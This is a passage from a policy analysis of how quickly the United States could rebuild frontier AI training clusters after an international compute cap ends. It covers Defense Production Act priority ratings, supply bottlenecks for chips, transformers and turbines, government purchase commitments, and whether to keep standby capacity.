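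The president can now use priority ratings whenever he considers them necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The end of an AI agreement would not qualify by itself, so he would have to declare an emergency first. That may not be hard. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* reports that Trump cited a national energy emergency he had already declared when he authorized financing for grid equipment in April 2026.

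Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Rating a few AI contracts probably would not require these findings, but rationing all AI chips would. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would also limit such control to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. Eighteen months might be long enough to replace the chips for a large cluster, but it would cover only half the wait for an American transformer.

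### Chips from Taiwan and memory from Korea

A rating can change who gets Nvidia's chips, even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Nvidia is an American company and has to put rated customers first when it schedules deliveries. It would also have to pass the rating to its suppliers, but the rating isn't binding outside the United States. TSMC could legally ignore it at its factories in Taiwan, as could SK Hynix and Samsung at their memory plants in South Korea.

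More American factories would help only partly. TSMC also makes advanced processors in Arizona, and the rating would bind it there. But Taiwan still does most of the advanced packaging, and a processor must be packaged with its memory before it can be used for AI training. Micron, the third large memory maker, is American but makes most of its memory in Asia.

The Defense Department has security of supply arrangements with some allies, under which each government asks its companies to prioritize the other's defense orders. South Korea has signed one, but Taiwan was not on the department's published list in 2025. The arrangements are not legally binding, and companies choose whether to take part. Because the arrangements cover defense orders, Korean officials could reasonably refuse to help a commercial AI company whose cluster did only a little work for the Pentagon.

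The US government has other ways to put pressure on foreign chipmakers, such as tariffs and export controls on the American equipment they use. These might work better than a priority rating, but they aren't part of the Defense Production Act, and a government that had just left an international agreement might need its allies' goodwill for other things.

### Moving chips from one American company to another

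Suppose three American companies each want a cluster the size of Colossus 2 after a cap, and each receives a quarter of the world's AI chips, with the remaining quarter going to foreign buyers. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier estimate for state C. World output is equivalent to about 417,000 H100s a month, and turning a blank wafer into a working server takes five months. The table shows when each company would have all its chips.

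| How Nvidia and other suppliers deliver the chips | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no ratings | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| American companies served one at a time | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| One at a time, with foreign buyers last | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |

Supplying the three American companies one at a time, instead of in equal shares, gets the first cluster ready seven months sooner and the last no later, without increasing chip production. A frontier training run needs a large number of chips together, and equal shares leave all three companies with partly filled buildings for months.

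The vaccine program had less to gain from this kind of concentration, because each extra dose was useful as soon as it was ready. For AI, concentration is probably the best argument for ratings. In a race with another country, the date of the first American cluster may matter more than the average date, and finishing that cluster seven months sooner would add seven months to the American lead if nothing else changed.

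The third company would still lose the chance to use its early chips for smaller training runs or to sell computing time, and it would finish seven months after a competitor it would otherwise have tied. All three would lobby for the first rating. If the government gave all three the same rating and delivery date, the result would depend on who had ordered first.

Moving foreign buyers to the back of the queue saves the first company only about one more month. It saves the third company almost three, but hospitals, banks and AI companies in allied countries would wait longer for their chips. India and Europe complained about American priority ratings for vaccines on much weaker evidence that they had lost supplies.

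The example also assumes that the companies were sharing the chips equally. A company with enough money can often secure a large share by ordering early or paying in advance, and a rating would then save it less time. Ratings would save more time for a government laboratory or a smaller company that couldn't outbid the largest cloud companies.

### Chips that cloud companies make for themselves

Some AI chips never reach the open market. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. Under Commerce's rules, a supplier may refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in that time, whichever is greater.

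Nvidia makes its chips to sell, so it could not use this exception to refuse a large rated order. It would have to accept any quantity it could deliver by the required date. The limit is therefore not the general ceiling that Bown saw in the similar health rules.

A cloud company that makes its own chips could protect most of them from rated orders. Suppose it made 400,000 chips over the past two years and sold 20,000, or 5 percent. If it will make a million over the next two years, then on a natural reading of the rule it would have to accept rated orders for up to 5 percent of those, or 50,000, and could keep the other 950,000. If it had sold none, it could refuse all rated orders for its chips.

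But the same companies routinely rent out their chips by the hour, so the exception would not let them refuse a rated order for computing time. The government could get the use of chips that it could not make the companies sell. It might have to place the order itself, because a supplier may refuse a rated order from a private customer that provides the same service. Amazon, for example, could refuse a rated order for computing time from Microsoft on those grounds, but not one from the Defense Department.

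### Who would wait longer for transformers and turbines?

The case for ratings is stronger for transformers than for chips in one respect, because many customers ahead in the queue are not AI companies. They include utilities replacing old equipment and connecting new homes and factories. Rating a data center's order would delay these customers as well as other data centers.

Suppose an American factory makes 100 large transformers a year and has 300 orders waiting. A new customer would normally wait three years. The table shows what happens if the government places rated orders. The table leaves out the time needed to design and build each transformer, which would remain even for an order at the front of the queue.

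| Rated transformers ordered | Longest wait for a rated order | Extra wait for each earlier order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 300 | 3 years | 3 years |

Priority ratings can work very well when there are few of them. If ten transformers are rated, they arrive three years sooner and everyone else waits five more weeks. With 300 ratings, the last rated buyer waits three years instead of six, but the average wait for customers who had already ordered rises from about 1.5 years to 4.5. Few people would notice the delay if the United States rebuilt one cluster this way, but rebuilding the whole industry would make other customers wait much longer.

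Even a short delay could be serious for a utility whose transformer had just failed. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used the Act to prioritize contracts for restoring electrical systems, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). A storm during an AI restart could lead to two rated orders for the same transformers. Both would probably have DO ratings, so Commerce might have to decide which went first.

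Large gas turbines have an even longer queue, with GE Vernova reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The company builds them in South Carolina, so a US priority rating would apply. A rated buyer could take a production slot from a utility, a foreign power company or another data center developer. If the slot came from another data center, the country would gain no AI capacity. Taking it from a utility would help the AI project, but other electricity customers might face higher prices or less reliable supply.

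Ratings would be less useful for the small rented turbines that xAI used to power Colossus 2 quickly. A rating can put a new rental order ahead of others, but it doesn't let the government take a machine that another customer is already using.

The wait for power also includes permits and a utility's study of whether the grid can handle a new connection, and a priority rating replaces neither. Senators reached a deal on faster permits in September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), but the deal would still allow up to two years for a full environmental review.

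### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday of that week to grant the military unrestricted access to its Claude models, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A senior Pentagon official told Semafor that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would invoke the Act and label the company a "supply chain risk" (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

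Anthropic refused, and the government gave it the label, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. The dispute therefore did not settle how much the Act would have allowed Hegseth to do.

Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government asks for. If it had demanded the existing model without Anthropic's contract restrictions, the government would have said this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would have said it had never offered such a product. He thinks the Act's broad language arguably favors the government there. But the Pentagon could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, which looks much more like demanding a new product.

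The difference matters because Commerce's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, has noted that some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept such orders. He thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

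Most of the government's demands in a restart after a cap would be easier to defend legally. Nvidia already sells chips and GE Vernova already sells turbines, so the government would only be asking them to serve a different customer first. Ordering an unwilling AI company to train a frontier model would be harder to defend, especially if the company had stopped such work because it thought it was dangerous. The government might not need such an order if other companies were eager to start.

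Courts could still slow the use of priority ratings. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs because judges are wary when the government claims vast powers from unclear laws. A company that challenged a rating would probably obey it under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The threat of compulsion alone may be enough to make a company cooperate, which would be faster than going to court.

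### Should the government use the Act more widely?

Supporters value the Act because it is flexible and already exists. Dodge called it one of the government's "most powerful and adaptable industrial policy tools". Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* reports that in 2024 he proposed using it to acquire semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud. Presidents of both parties have also used it well outside the military. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used it to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis, according to AP.

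The Act's authority to approve cooperation between competitors could also help. In June 2026, Trump authorized the Defense Department to use it for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A similar agreement under this authority could let AI companies, chipmakers and utilities tell officials which sites were ready for chips and which were still waiting for electricity. This would address a weakness of ratings, which can speed chips to a site that has no electricity to run them. The authority also continues during a lapse in the Act.

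Critics think presidents have stretched the law too far. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime law that has become a general tool for intervening in the economy and subsidizing favored industries. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected when President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI companies report safety test results, arguing that this made the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI. It also doubted that AI was close to being dangerous, because no model could yet match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad, a level models reached in 2025. Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office, but his administration then threatened to use much stronger powers under the same law against Anthropic.

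In Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*, Philip Rossetti of the R Street Institute makes the economic objection that the Biden administration used the Act to reorganize markets instead of increasing production, which harms whoever loses the resources. He is right that ratings do this, and a rating for AI chips would do the same. But a government trying to finish one cluster before a rival country does might accept that harm, because it would care more about where the next million chips went than how many the world made that year.

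It would also need people who could make those choices well. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute writes that the Defense Department's offices for the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. The vaccine program could send officers into factories and begin with a list of supplies that six companies had in common. For an AI restart, officials would have to know which data centers had power, which had working networks and which chip orders could wait. Much of this information would have to come from companies competing for the same ratings.

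## Would purchase commitments and building in parallel still save time?

Purchase commitments and parallel building would probably save less time for AI than they did for vaccines. The companies that build frontier clusters can usually pay for them, and they already order chips, buildings and power at the same time. Commitments would help most if companies held back because they feared the cap would return. With all the work overlapping, reassembly would take an estimated one to five months for an intact cluster, and from about 10 months to five years if the chips were gone. Much of the spread in the second estimate depends on whether someone had kept the site and its power supply.

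### A week of private spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies spend in a week what the government had committed to its six vaccine companies by the end of 2020.

Unlike Moderna, which needed federal money to build a commercial supply chain, these companies can build a cluster without it. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A purchase commitment would mostly pay these companies for something they were going to do anyway. The economists who advised governments in 2020 had a similar doubt about purchase commitments for vaccines, since a company with a working vaccine could expect to find buyers.

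Money was getting tighter, however. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow.

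A cap could make borrowing harder. Companies would still owe money on clusters they could no longer use for their main purpose, and lenders would remember that when the cap ended. So although finance was plentiful in 2026, it might not be when reassembly began, especially for smaller developers.

### The risk that the cap returns

A vaccine company that built early risked losing its investment if the trial failed. An AI company knows that the chips will work, so its main risk after a cap is political. The countries could sign a new agreement a year later, which might leave a new cluster idle or doing less profitable work.

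Suppose a cluster the size of Colossus 2 costs $40 billion, with $30 billion for chips and $10 billion for buildings and power. (The chip figure is close to what 1.1 million H100s would have cost at 2025 prices. The rest of the example is invented.) If the cap returns just as the cluster opens, the owner can recover half the cost by selling equipment or using it for permitted work, and loses $20 billion. The company breaks even on average if

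profit without a new cap = loss if the cap returns × chance it returns ÷ chance it does not

With a 10 percent chance of a new cap, the company needs an expected profit of about $2.2 billion. At 30 percent it needs $8.6 billion, and at 50 percent, $20 billion. A company racing to build the most advanced AI might accept even a 50 percent chance. A maker of transformers or gas turbines probably wouldn't, because its profits are smaller and a new factory must run for many years to pay off.

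The government could take on some of this risk in several ways. It could make standby payments, which cover the cost of keeping a site ready while a cap is in force. It could guarantee to buy computing time if a new cap took away the cluster's other customers. Or it could lend part of the construction cost, with the cluster as its only security. The table shows what each would cost if there were a 30 percent chance that the cap returned for three years. The figures are based on chips losing a quarter of their original value each year and on a cost of $1 billion a year to keep the buildings and power.

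| Commitment | Terms | Cost if the cap returns | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby payment without chips | $1 billion a year for buildings and power | $3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Standby payment with chips | $8.5 billion a year for the whole cluster | $25.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Guaranteed purchase | Half the computing time, at $8.5 billion a year for the whole cluster | $12.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
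| Loan | $20 billion, of which the government recovers half | $10 billion | $3 billion |

Keeping the chips ready for three years would cost more than compensating the owner for the $20 billion loss. Chips are expensive to hold in reserve because they lose value even when idle. If the cap let the cluster keep running existing models, its customers would cover much of the cost and the government might pay very little.

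Capacity that the government pays to keep on standby also needs regular testing. The government had paid to keep Emergent's Baltimore plant ready for an emergency, but the plant was not ready when one came. A data center is easier to check, since inspectors can ask the owner to switch on the power and run a short test job. Under a cap, however, the other members would have to agree to the test.

Purchase commitments would probably save more time if the government made them to equipment suppliers rather than to cloud companies. A cloud company that expects to make money from AI doesn't need the government to promise to buy its computing time. But a maker of electrical transformers that fears a new cap might add a production line if the government promised to buy the line's output for ten years. Operation Warp Speed spent relatively little on suppliers, and shortages of their materials slowed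 vaccine production.

Loans are the cheapest of the larger commitments in this example, because a successful borrower repays them. The government already lends to related industries. In November 2026, the Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital announced $925 million in conditional loans for battery materials, semiconductors, radar and drones (Setty, 2026, *DOD Inks $925M In Loans For US Defense Manufacturing*). That would pay for about 2 percent of the example cluster.

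These commitments would give insured companies less reason to oppose a new cap, which could make an agreement easier to reach. But the government would owe billions of dollars on the day it signed, and officials who disliked the agreement would certainly use that cost to argue against it.

### The April 2026 determinations

The nearest existing example of such commitments is in energy. On 20 April 2026, President Trump signed a series of findings under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance production. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (White House, 2026) covers "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", including engineering, site preparation, permitting and factories. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (White House, 2026) covers grid equipment such as transformers and the special steel inside them, circuit breakers and transmission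 lines.

Both documents declare these things essential to national defense and say private industry can't provide them in time without help. They authorize the Energy Department to buy equipment, commit to future purchases and finance new production. Each also waives several of the law's usual conditions because of the energy emergency Trump had already declared.

Neither document mentions data centers or artificial intelligence, but the language is broad enough to cover a power plant or a substation that serves a data center, and the second document gives long production lead times as one of its reasons. Stretching either document to cover AI chips would be much harder. In a restart, the government could probably use them for the power supply right away but would need a new determination for the computing equipment.

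It would also need more money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the funding to $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025, available until the end of September 2027. By late October 2026, the Energy Department had announced plans for most of it:

| Date in 2026 | Project | Maximum federal share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
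| 4 June | Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| 5 October | Transmission line in Alaska | $150 million |
| 16 October | Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| 19 October | Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| 22 October | Oil refineries, not yet selected | $150 million |
| Total | | $892 million |

The Alaska and refinery figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) and *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). These amounts are upper limits on planned spending. About 78 percent of the total was for coal, oil and gas projects, and the rest was for the grid.

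When Trump announced the coal funding, he cited the need for enough power for AI data centers, according to ENR. Critics quoted by Utility Dive called the funding an abuse of emergency powers to support an industry that can no longer compete. Officials announced several of the October projects alongside Republicans in contested election races, according to Roll Call. Officials running a fund for restarting AI would face the same temptation to choose projects for reasons other than speed.

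The Virginia and West Virginia project is the closest to what a data center needs. Workers will put higher-capacity wires on existing lines and install sensors that show how much power each line can safely carry in the current weather. *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) says this will add about 290 megawatts of capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades. But the project will take 48 months (Roll Call says two years), and 290 megawatts is less than a third of the power that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 was using by June 2026.

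Funding began fairly quickly. The Energy Department announced the coal projects 45 days after the determinations, slightly less time than Operation Warp Speed took to reach its first large production deal. Ordinary grants are slower. On 30 October 2026 the department offered $237 million for transformers and other grid equipment, with awards due on 23 September 2027, according to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026). Most of the work therefore can't begin until almost 11 months after the offer, and the larger projects may then take up to four years.

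It is harder to tell whether federal money causes projects or pays for ones that would have happened anyway. In September 2026 the department announced almost $2 billion in separate grants for 31 grid projects. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not know whether the projects would have happened without the money, according to KSL's *Energy Department will spend $2B to squeeze more electricity*. Many recipients had been considering the work but had not "quite pulled the trigger", so the grants may have saved some time even on projects that would eventually have gone ahead. Only three of the 31 project summaries mention AI or data centers, according to TechRadar's *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid* (2026), although half the value is in projects meant partly for "new large loads", a category that includes data centers.

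Other federal policies could work against this spending. An order Trump signed in August 2026 lets the Energy Department restrict foreign-made grid equipment that it links to certain foreign companies and considers a security risk, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The security reasons may be good, but a developer counting on an imported transformer might have to wait for an American one.

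### Data centers leave the critical technologies list

While the government was putting money into power, it removed data centers from its list of critical and emerging technologies. The 2024 version included "high-performance data storage and data centers" under advanced computing. The new version, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, omits them. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that cloud services, grid integration and gas turbines also disappeared from the list.

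The appendix describes the list as having a "narrower focus" than all technologies important to national security, but it does not explain individual deletions. The main text of the White House strategy tells agencies to fund research that complements rather than competes with private investment, and to rely more on companies in the later stages of development. Mugglehead's *White House cuts data centers, batteries from critical technology list* (2026) infers that Washington now sees building data centers as a commercial matter. This fits the strategy's general approach but is not an official reason. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* sees less of a change, because "data management, including storage and security" is still on the list.

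The deletion probably has little direct effect on Title III. Agencies use the list for export controls, research budgets and foreign investment reviews, and the president can make a Title III determination about something that isn't on it. He made one for grid equipment four months before grid integration came off the list. Supercomputing for AI, advanced chip packaging and large AI models remain on the list. Still, an official seeking public money for a private data center would now have a harder case to make.

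The government has supported data centers mainly by making them easier to build. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for qualifying projects and directs agencies to allow data centers on suitable federal land. For companies that have money but are waiting for permission, this may save more time than a purchase commitment.

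### What AI companies already build in parallel

Vaccine makers saved three to seven months by starting production during their trials, but overlapping stages of work is already normal for AI data centers. xAI had the first chips at Colossus 2 running less than eight months after it started clearing land. It could not have met that schedule if it had finished the building, then looked for electricity, and then ordered the chips.

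The closest equivalent to manufacturing at risk would be ordering equipment before the cap ended. If a country had to give four months' notice, as Finke suggests, its companies could order chips and transformers on the first day of the notice period and be four months ahead when the cap ended. Some might hesitate, since the countries could still settle their dispute and keep the cap, leaving the companies with equipment they no longer needed. A guaranteed purchase could cover that loss, and this is probably the best use for one. But ordering early works only if the agreement allows it, and the draft treaty written for MIRI would instead require a departing country to disable its large clusters during its notice period.

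### A critical path for each starting state

The next table gives a rough time in months for each step in rebuilding a cluster the size of Colossus 2. The figures for chip factories, chips, power and installation (except in state A) follow the lead times already described, as does the upper figure for buildings. The other figures are assumptions that turn estimates such as "weeks to months" into numbers so they can be added.

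| Step | State A (intact) | State B (stored chips) | State C (no chips) | State D (no chip factories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen chip factories | | | | 120 or more |
| Make the chips | | | 8–16 | 8–16 |
| Ship and test stored chips | | 0.5–1 | | |
| Prepare buildings and cooling | | | 0 if kept, otherwise 12–24 | 12–24 |
| Obtain power | | | 0 if kept, otherwise 3–60 | 3–60 |
| Install servers and networks | 0–1 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
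| Restore software | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Bring back AI staff | 0.5–4 | 0.5–4 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Test the full cluster | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |

If each step waits for the one before, the total is the sum of the column. In a parallel plan, most steps run at the same time, and a step waits only for those it depends on. Nobody can install chips before they arrive or test a cluster without power. If the building is ready, technicians can install each batch of chips as it arrives, so the plan allows one month for the last batch. The final column assumes that priority ratings, money or luck shortens the longest step by 25 percent.

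| Starting state | One step after another | In parallel | In parallel, longest step 25% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5–7 months | 1–5 months | 1–4 months |
| B | 4–12 months | 3–7 months | 2.5–6 months |
| C, site and power kept | 12.5–31 months | 9.5–18 months | 7.5–14 months |
| C, site and power lost | 27.5–115 months | 14.5–61 months | 11.5–46 months |
| D | 148–235 months or more | 130–138 months or more | 100–108 months or more |

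Parallel work saves the most time when there is a lot to build. It cuts the total roughly in half if the chips, site and power are all gone, but saves at most two months in state A. Private companies would do roughly what the parallel column shows without any help, so the government can't take credit for the difference between the first two columns. The difference between the last two columns is a fairer measure of what the government's tools could add. It ranges from zero in the fastest version of state A to 15 months in the slowest version of state C and about 30 months in state D.

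In state C, the fastest case in which the site and power are gone takes 14.5 months, with 12 for the building, two for installation and half a month for testing. The chips arrive in month 8 and sit unused for four months until the building is finished. Finishing the building three months sooner saves three months, but finishing it six months sooner saves only five, because the technicians would then be waiting for chips.

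The 25 percent saving is also not always possible. In the fastest version of state C with the site kept, the chips take eight months because the cluster already gets all of the world's output. No rating or payment could give it more, so getting below eight months would require expanding production or using fewer chips. In the slowest version, the cluster gets a quarter of world output, and raising its share to about 38 percent would cut the wait from 16 months to 12.

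The range for State D is narrow only because most of the total comes from one rough judgment, that rebuilding the chip industry would take a decade or more. The real uncertainty is much larger, because the rebuilding time depends on how thoroughly the factories had closed.

Published figures give a partial check on these totals. The first Colossus cluster took about four months in an existing building with chips available, which falls within the range for state B. Colossus 2 took 15.5 months from the first land clearing to 946 megawatts, which is close to the fastest case for state C if the site is lost. The sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to 3.6 years. The upper limit of 61 months is longer than any of these because it assumes that the developer waits five years for new turbines and can't rent any in the meantime.

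### What money cannot overlap

Some steps have to happen in order no matter how much anyone spends. A factory builds a chip in layers, each on top of the last, and then packages it with its memory. The totals for state C are based on an assumed five months from a blank wafer to a working server. More money can pay for more wafers at once, but each still takes about as long. The two-month safety follow-up in the vaccine trials set a similar limit.

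The steps of a training run also have to happen in order, because each one adjusts the numbers that the previous one produced, though a larger cluster can do each step faster. If a new frontier run takes three months, it adds three months to every total in the table. In the fastest version of state A, the United States would have its cluster working after one month and its new model after four, so training would take three-quarters of the time.

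Developers could start training before the whole cluster is built. If half the chips are running three months early, a run that needs three months on the full cluster would be half finished when the remaining chips come online. Engineers would have to change the setup mid-run, which adds some risk of errors. Vaccine makers could not save time this way because they could not release doses before testing was complete.

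Staff also need the full cluster to get back in practice. They could run smaller jobs on each batch of chips as it arrived, but some problems would appear only when all the chips were running.

### Should a country keep capacity on standby?

Based on these estimates, a country could probably rebuild fastest by preserving capacity during the cap. But a country that can resume quickly gives the others less warning. Suppose two countries each need 14.5 months to rebuild without standby capacity (state C with the site lost), or 3 months with stored chips and a working site (state B). The United States resumes openly, and its rival starts one month later. The table uses the fastest parallel estimates.

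| Who has standby capacity | Months until the US can train | Months until the rival can train | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.5 | 15.5 | 1 |
| Only the United States | 3 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Only the rival | 14.5 | 4 | −10.5 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A country that cares only about its lead is better off with standby capacity, whatever the other country does. If both have it, the lead is one month, the same as if neither did, but they have 3 months to settle the dispute instead of 14.5. Two governments that trusted each other's inspectors would prefer that neither kept standby capacity.

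The argument for keeping standby capacity is that inspectors might miss a rival's hidden chips, and without that capacity the American government could be more than ten months behind. The White House strategy similarly says that mutual restraint on weapons can serve American interests, and that the United States will maintain "persistent readiness" in case adversaries abandon it. The strategy's examples are biological, chemical and space weapons, not AI, but the same officials would probably want the same protection under a compute cap. Without it, they might refuse to sign.

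Standby capacity could also discourage cheating, but only if it is ready and the other side knows it is. That is another reason to allow inspections and tests.

The case against standby clusters is strongest in a crisis. If both sides could resume training within months, each would worry that the other was about to start, and a false alarm could end the agreement before anyone had checked the facts. Standby clusters would also give inspectors more to watch, since a chip held in reserve for an emergency is the same as one that someone plans to misuse. And companies receiving standby payments would employ people whose jobs depended on training starting again.

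An intermediate option is to keep the buildings and power but not the chips. In state C, this cuts the slowest estimate from 61 months to 18, while the fastest is still 9.5 months. A government would no longer have to fear a five-year rebuild if the cap failed, and its partners would have most of a year's warning. This standby was also the cheapest in the cost example, at $1 billion a year compared with $8.5 billion for the whole cluster. The power plant could supply other customers in the meantime, which would reduce the cost further and make the site look less like preparation for breaking the agreement.

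Gas turbines and transformers are also easier to allow under a cap because they have many other uses. Spending such as the $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia would make a later restart somewhat faster, and few countries would call it a violation. Whether preparing the power supply alone is enough depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips. A government that thought a rival could secretly assemble a cluster in less than nine months would still want some chips in reserve.
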